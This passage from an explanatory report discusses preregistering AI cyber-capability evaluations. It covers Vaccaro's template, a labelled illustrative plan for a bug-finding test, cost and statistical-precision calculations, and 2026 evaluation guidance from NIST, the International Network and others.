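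Vaccaro has not tested whether the template makes published results more accurate. The evidence from psychology is more mixed than Vaccaro's paper suggests. The paper cites van den Akker and colleagues among those who found more null results in preregistered studies, but their matched comparison found almost no difference in the share of positive results.

### The opposing views in Vaccaro's paper

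One of the six objections Vaccaro answers comes from Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment "costs $1 and 30 seconds to run". Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make it more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for a result they like. Reviewers of published medical studies can also redo their analyses at almost no cost, and their field has widely accepted registration. The objection is stronger where a sceptical reader can rerun the experiment, but in cyber testing a reader often can't afford to run even one of the dozens of configurations that a developer can.

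Vaccaro supports publishing code for others to check but points out that the code covers only the final configuration. Reviewers would have to guess which alternatives the researchers had tried and pay to run them.

Researchers could also explore widely and register only what worked. Vaccaro addresses this with the pilot history, which a dishonest researcher would have to falsify. This makes cheating riskier but doesn't prevent it.

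Vaccaro responds to the complaint that any single configuration is arbitrary by saying that researchers can register a set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results. Preregistration also doesn't require significance tests, since a plan can specify an estimate and its margin of error. That suits cyber tests, most of which measure a success rate. Plans need not stifle chance discoveries either, because researchers can still publish these if they label them as exploratory.

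### An invented plan for a bug-finding test

The illustrative plan below adapts Vaccaro's template to measure how often a model finds a memory flaw in unfamiliar code without hints. No one has run this test, and all its numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 flaws from 40 programs, drawn at random from those that maintainers fixed after the model's training ended. Each has a patched twin, the same code with the fix |
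| Model | Exact version, dates of access, temperature, reasoning effort, and whether its safeguards are on |
| Scaffold | One frozen version with its full prompts and tools, and no internet access |
| Attempts | Ten on each vulnerable program and ten on each twin, in random order |
| Token cap | 50 million per attempt, with one possible extension to 100 million |
| Extension rule | If eight or more of the 400 attempts on vulnerable code first succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens, all attempts that ran out of tokens continue, including those on twins |
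| Main measure | Share of attempts on vulnerable code that produce an input that crashes the program but not its twin, averaged over the 40 tasks |
| False positives | Share of attempts on twins in which the agent reports the repaired flaw |
| Crashed runs | One rerun if the test machine or the model's provider failed. A second crash counts as a failure |
| Pilots | Six configurations, each with three attempts at 12 separate tuning tasks, and all six scores |
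| Interpretation | The model is "below the 20% threshold" only if the whole 95% interval is below 20% |
| Deviations | A dated log of each change, the reason, and which results the team had already seen |

Some models reported the FreeBSD flaw even in the repaired code, and the twins guard against this error. The team doesn't tell the agent which version it has. If the agent finds a different, real bug in either version, the team reports it to the maintainers and lists it as an exploratory finding.

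The extension rule reduces the risk that a low cap hides the model's ability. If each attempt had a 5% chance of first succeeding between 25 and 50 million tokens, about 20 of the 400 attempts would do so, and the count would rarely fall below eight. The team also reports the success rate at 5, 10, 25 and 50 million tokens, whether or not the rule takes effect.

The team identifies crashed runs with a script that has no access to the scores, which keeps the definition strict. A timeout caused by the agent's own slow command counts as a failure, as does a refusal. The team publishes the number of each and what the score would be if every crashed run counted as a failure.

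Readers can compare the pilot scores with the final result. Suppose the chosen configuration solved 42% of the tuning attempts, the best of the six, and then scored 30% on the 40 registered tasks. The tuning tasks may have been easier, but some of the gap probably came from picking the luckiest configuration. Without the pilot scores, readers wouldn't know about the gap, and a team without a plan might have published the 42%.

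### What the test would cost

At 20 cents per million tokens, an attempt that uses all 50 million tokens costs $10, about the same as AISI's average run at that limit. The 400 attempts on vulnerable code would cost up to $4,000, and the twins would double that to $8,000. If the extension rule took effect, the total could reach $16,000. The 216 pilot attempts would add at most $2,160.

At that token price, these figures are upper limits, excluding reruns, because an attempt costs less if the agent succeeds or gives up early. The expense would be minor for a developer but might matter to a university group, especially one that wanted to compare three models or have two other teams repeat the work.

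### How certain the result would be

Suppose the model succeeds in 120 of its 400 attempts, or 30%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 25.5% to 34.5%. But ten attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than single attempts at ten different tasks.

Let p be the average success rate, T the number of tasks and m the number of attempts per task. Let ρ be the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. If all tasks are equally hard, ρ is 0. If each task always succeeds or always fails, it is 1. Then

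standard error = √( p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / T ).

If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 41%. The 400 attempts give only as much precision as about 73 independent ones. After the test, the team can estimate the standard error without assuming a value for ρ by dividing the standard deviation of the 40 tasks' success rates by √40.

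More tasks would help far more than more attempts:

| Design | Attempts on vulnerable code | Standard error (p = 30%, ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 10 attempts each | 400 | 5.4 points |
| 40 tasks, 20 attempts each | 800 | 5.2 points |
| 80 tasks, 5 attempts each | 400 | 4.0 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 attempt each | 400 | 2.3 points |

The twins don't need ten attempts each either. Cutting them to three would save up to $2,800 and, if ρ is again 0.5, widen the margin of error on the false-positive rate by only about a tenth. Ten attempts are more useful on the vulnerable code, where they show which tasks the model solves reliably and which only occasionally. Preparing another task, with a working build and a patched twin, may also cost more than running the existing ones again.

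A claim about similar tasks in general needs the wider interval. For a claim about these 40 tasks alone, differences between tasks don't add to the standard error, which falls to 1.6 points. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that NIST's draft guide distinguishes the same two sources of variation, chance in the model's answers and chance in the selection of tasks. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers statistical models that handle both, using results from 22 language models on three general benchmarks, none of which tests hacking.

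Ignoring the clustering could change a safety decision. Under the plan's rule, a model would have to score about 12% or less for its whole interval to fall below the 20% threshold. If the team treated all 400 attempts as independent, a score of 16% would be low enough.

The test says much less about any single task. If all ten attempts at one task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. For a flaw that matters more than the others, the team could register 100 attempts, at a cost of up to $1,000. If they all failed, the upper limit would be

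1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

This limit is slightly lower than the 3.6% limit for Claude Sonnet 3.5's 100 failures in Heelan's test, because it puts the whole 5% allowance for error at one end of the range instead of splitting it between both ends. Even a 3% success rate would give an attacker about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This limit applies only to this scaffold and token cap.

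### Exploration and short-lived models

Eliciting what a model can do takes a lot of trial and error, and a plan frozen too early could lock in a poor scaffold. The invented plan avoids this by scheduling exploration before registration, on separate tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the EU, recommends the same separation. It suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. It describes tuning on the scored items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

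Separate tasks don't help if the team discovers a problem only during the registered test. Suppose the scaffold cuts off long error messages, causing the agent to fail 15 tasks. The team can repair the scaffold and rerun those tasks, but it has already seen the results, so the new score is exploratory. A new registered score would need fresh tasks, which may be scarce because the flaws must be newer than the model's training data. The exploratory score may still be the better guide to the danger, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it because it wasn't registered.

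Developers replace their models within months, while a full registered report in fuzzing took about a year. An evaluator could instead register one protocol, have it reviewed once, and file a short update for each new model with its version and access dates. Using the same protocol would also make the models easier to compare.

But the protocol would become outdated. A later model's training data may include descriptions of the 40 flaws, and a scaffold built for one model may limit the next one's performance. The evaluator would then have to replace the tasks and run the older model on the new ones, or the two scores wouldn't be comparable. This adds to the cost, and the rerun is impossible if the developer has already withdrawn the older model.

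### Secret scaffolds and private rehearsals

A detailed plan that includes a powerful scaffold could help attackers, but this is often a weak reason for secrecy. Anthropic openly described the simple scaffold it used in its April searches, and several effective scanners are already public. An evaluator with a more dangerous scaffold could publish a hash of the code, the budgets and the pilot scores, and deposit the code itself with a government institute. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, accepts that disclosure norms will vary but sets out principles meant for all evaluators.

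Most readers can't repeat a test if its scaffold is sealed, and the scaffold can affect the results more than the model does, as it did on Semgrep's benchmark. The institute would need enough staff and computing budget to run the deposited code, because storing it would show only that the evaluator hadn't changed it.

The hardest problem is that a developer can run the whole test privately, see a convenient result and register the plan the next day. Vaccaro relies on the pilot history and a signed statement that data collection has not begun. Both raise the penalty for lying, but nobody outside the company can check them.

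A better defence is to register a test that nobody could have run yet. The plan could commit the evaluator to using the first 40 suitable flaws that maintainers fix after the registration date. Alternatively, an outside body could keep the tasks secret until the plan is public. NIST has begun testing models on unseen data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process images and text. The same approach seems usable for cyber tests.

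Future flaws aren't a complete solution, because developers may know about them before the public does. Anthropic has reported thousands of bugs that are still unpatched, so some of the next 40 fixes could easily be for bugs its own models had found. The plan would have to exclude any flaw the developer had reported. A developer could also test its model on similar flaws, estimate how it would do on the registered test, and register only if it liked the estimate. Requiring a registered test for every major model would prevent that, but an evaluator can't impose such a rule alone.

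### What published guidance asks for in 2026

AI 800-2, NIST's draft guide for voluntary use, has been open to revision since January and does not appear to be final yet. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says that, under the draft, evaluators should state what they are measuring, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft also treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each task. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task themselves, urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

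In November, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February. It concerns uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI, so it is less relevant to a test of an agent working alone.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, is voluntary. The International Network notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a bug-finding test, internal validity would mean that the score reflects the model's ability and not a faulty set-up, external validity that the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility that another team could get the same result. The invented plan would help most with internal validity and reproducibility.

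*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more detailed standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Reed (2025) used the standard to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological misuse, so a cyber evaluator could borrow the scoring system but would need different criteria.

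*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework specifically for hacking tests. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not released the document or the measures it would use, so the framework may be of little use to other evaluators.

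The International Network comes closest to asking for a registered plan. It completed its guidance in July, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this as the network's first such document. The guidance tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It formally excludes tests of agents but says that many of its practices apply to them. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before setting up the model. The definition doesn't mention publishing the plan, so an evaluator could satisfy it with a private document.
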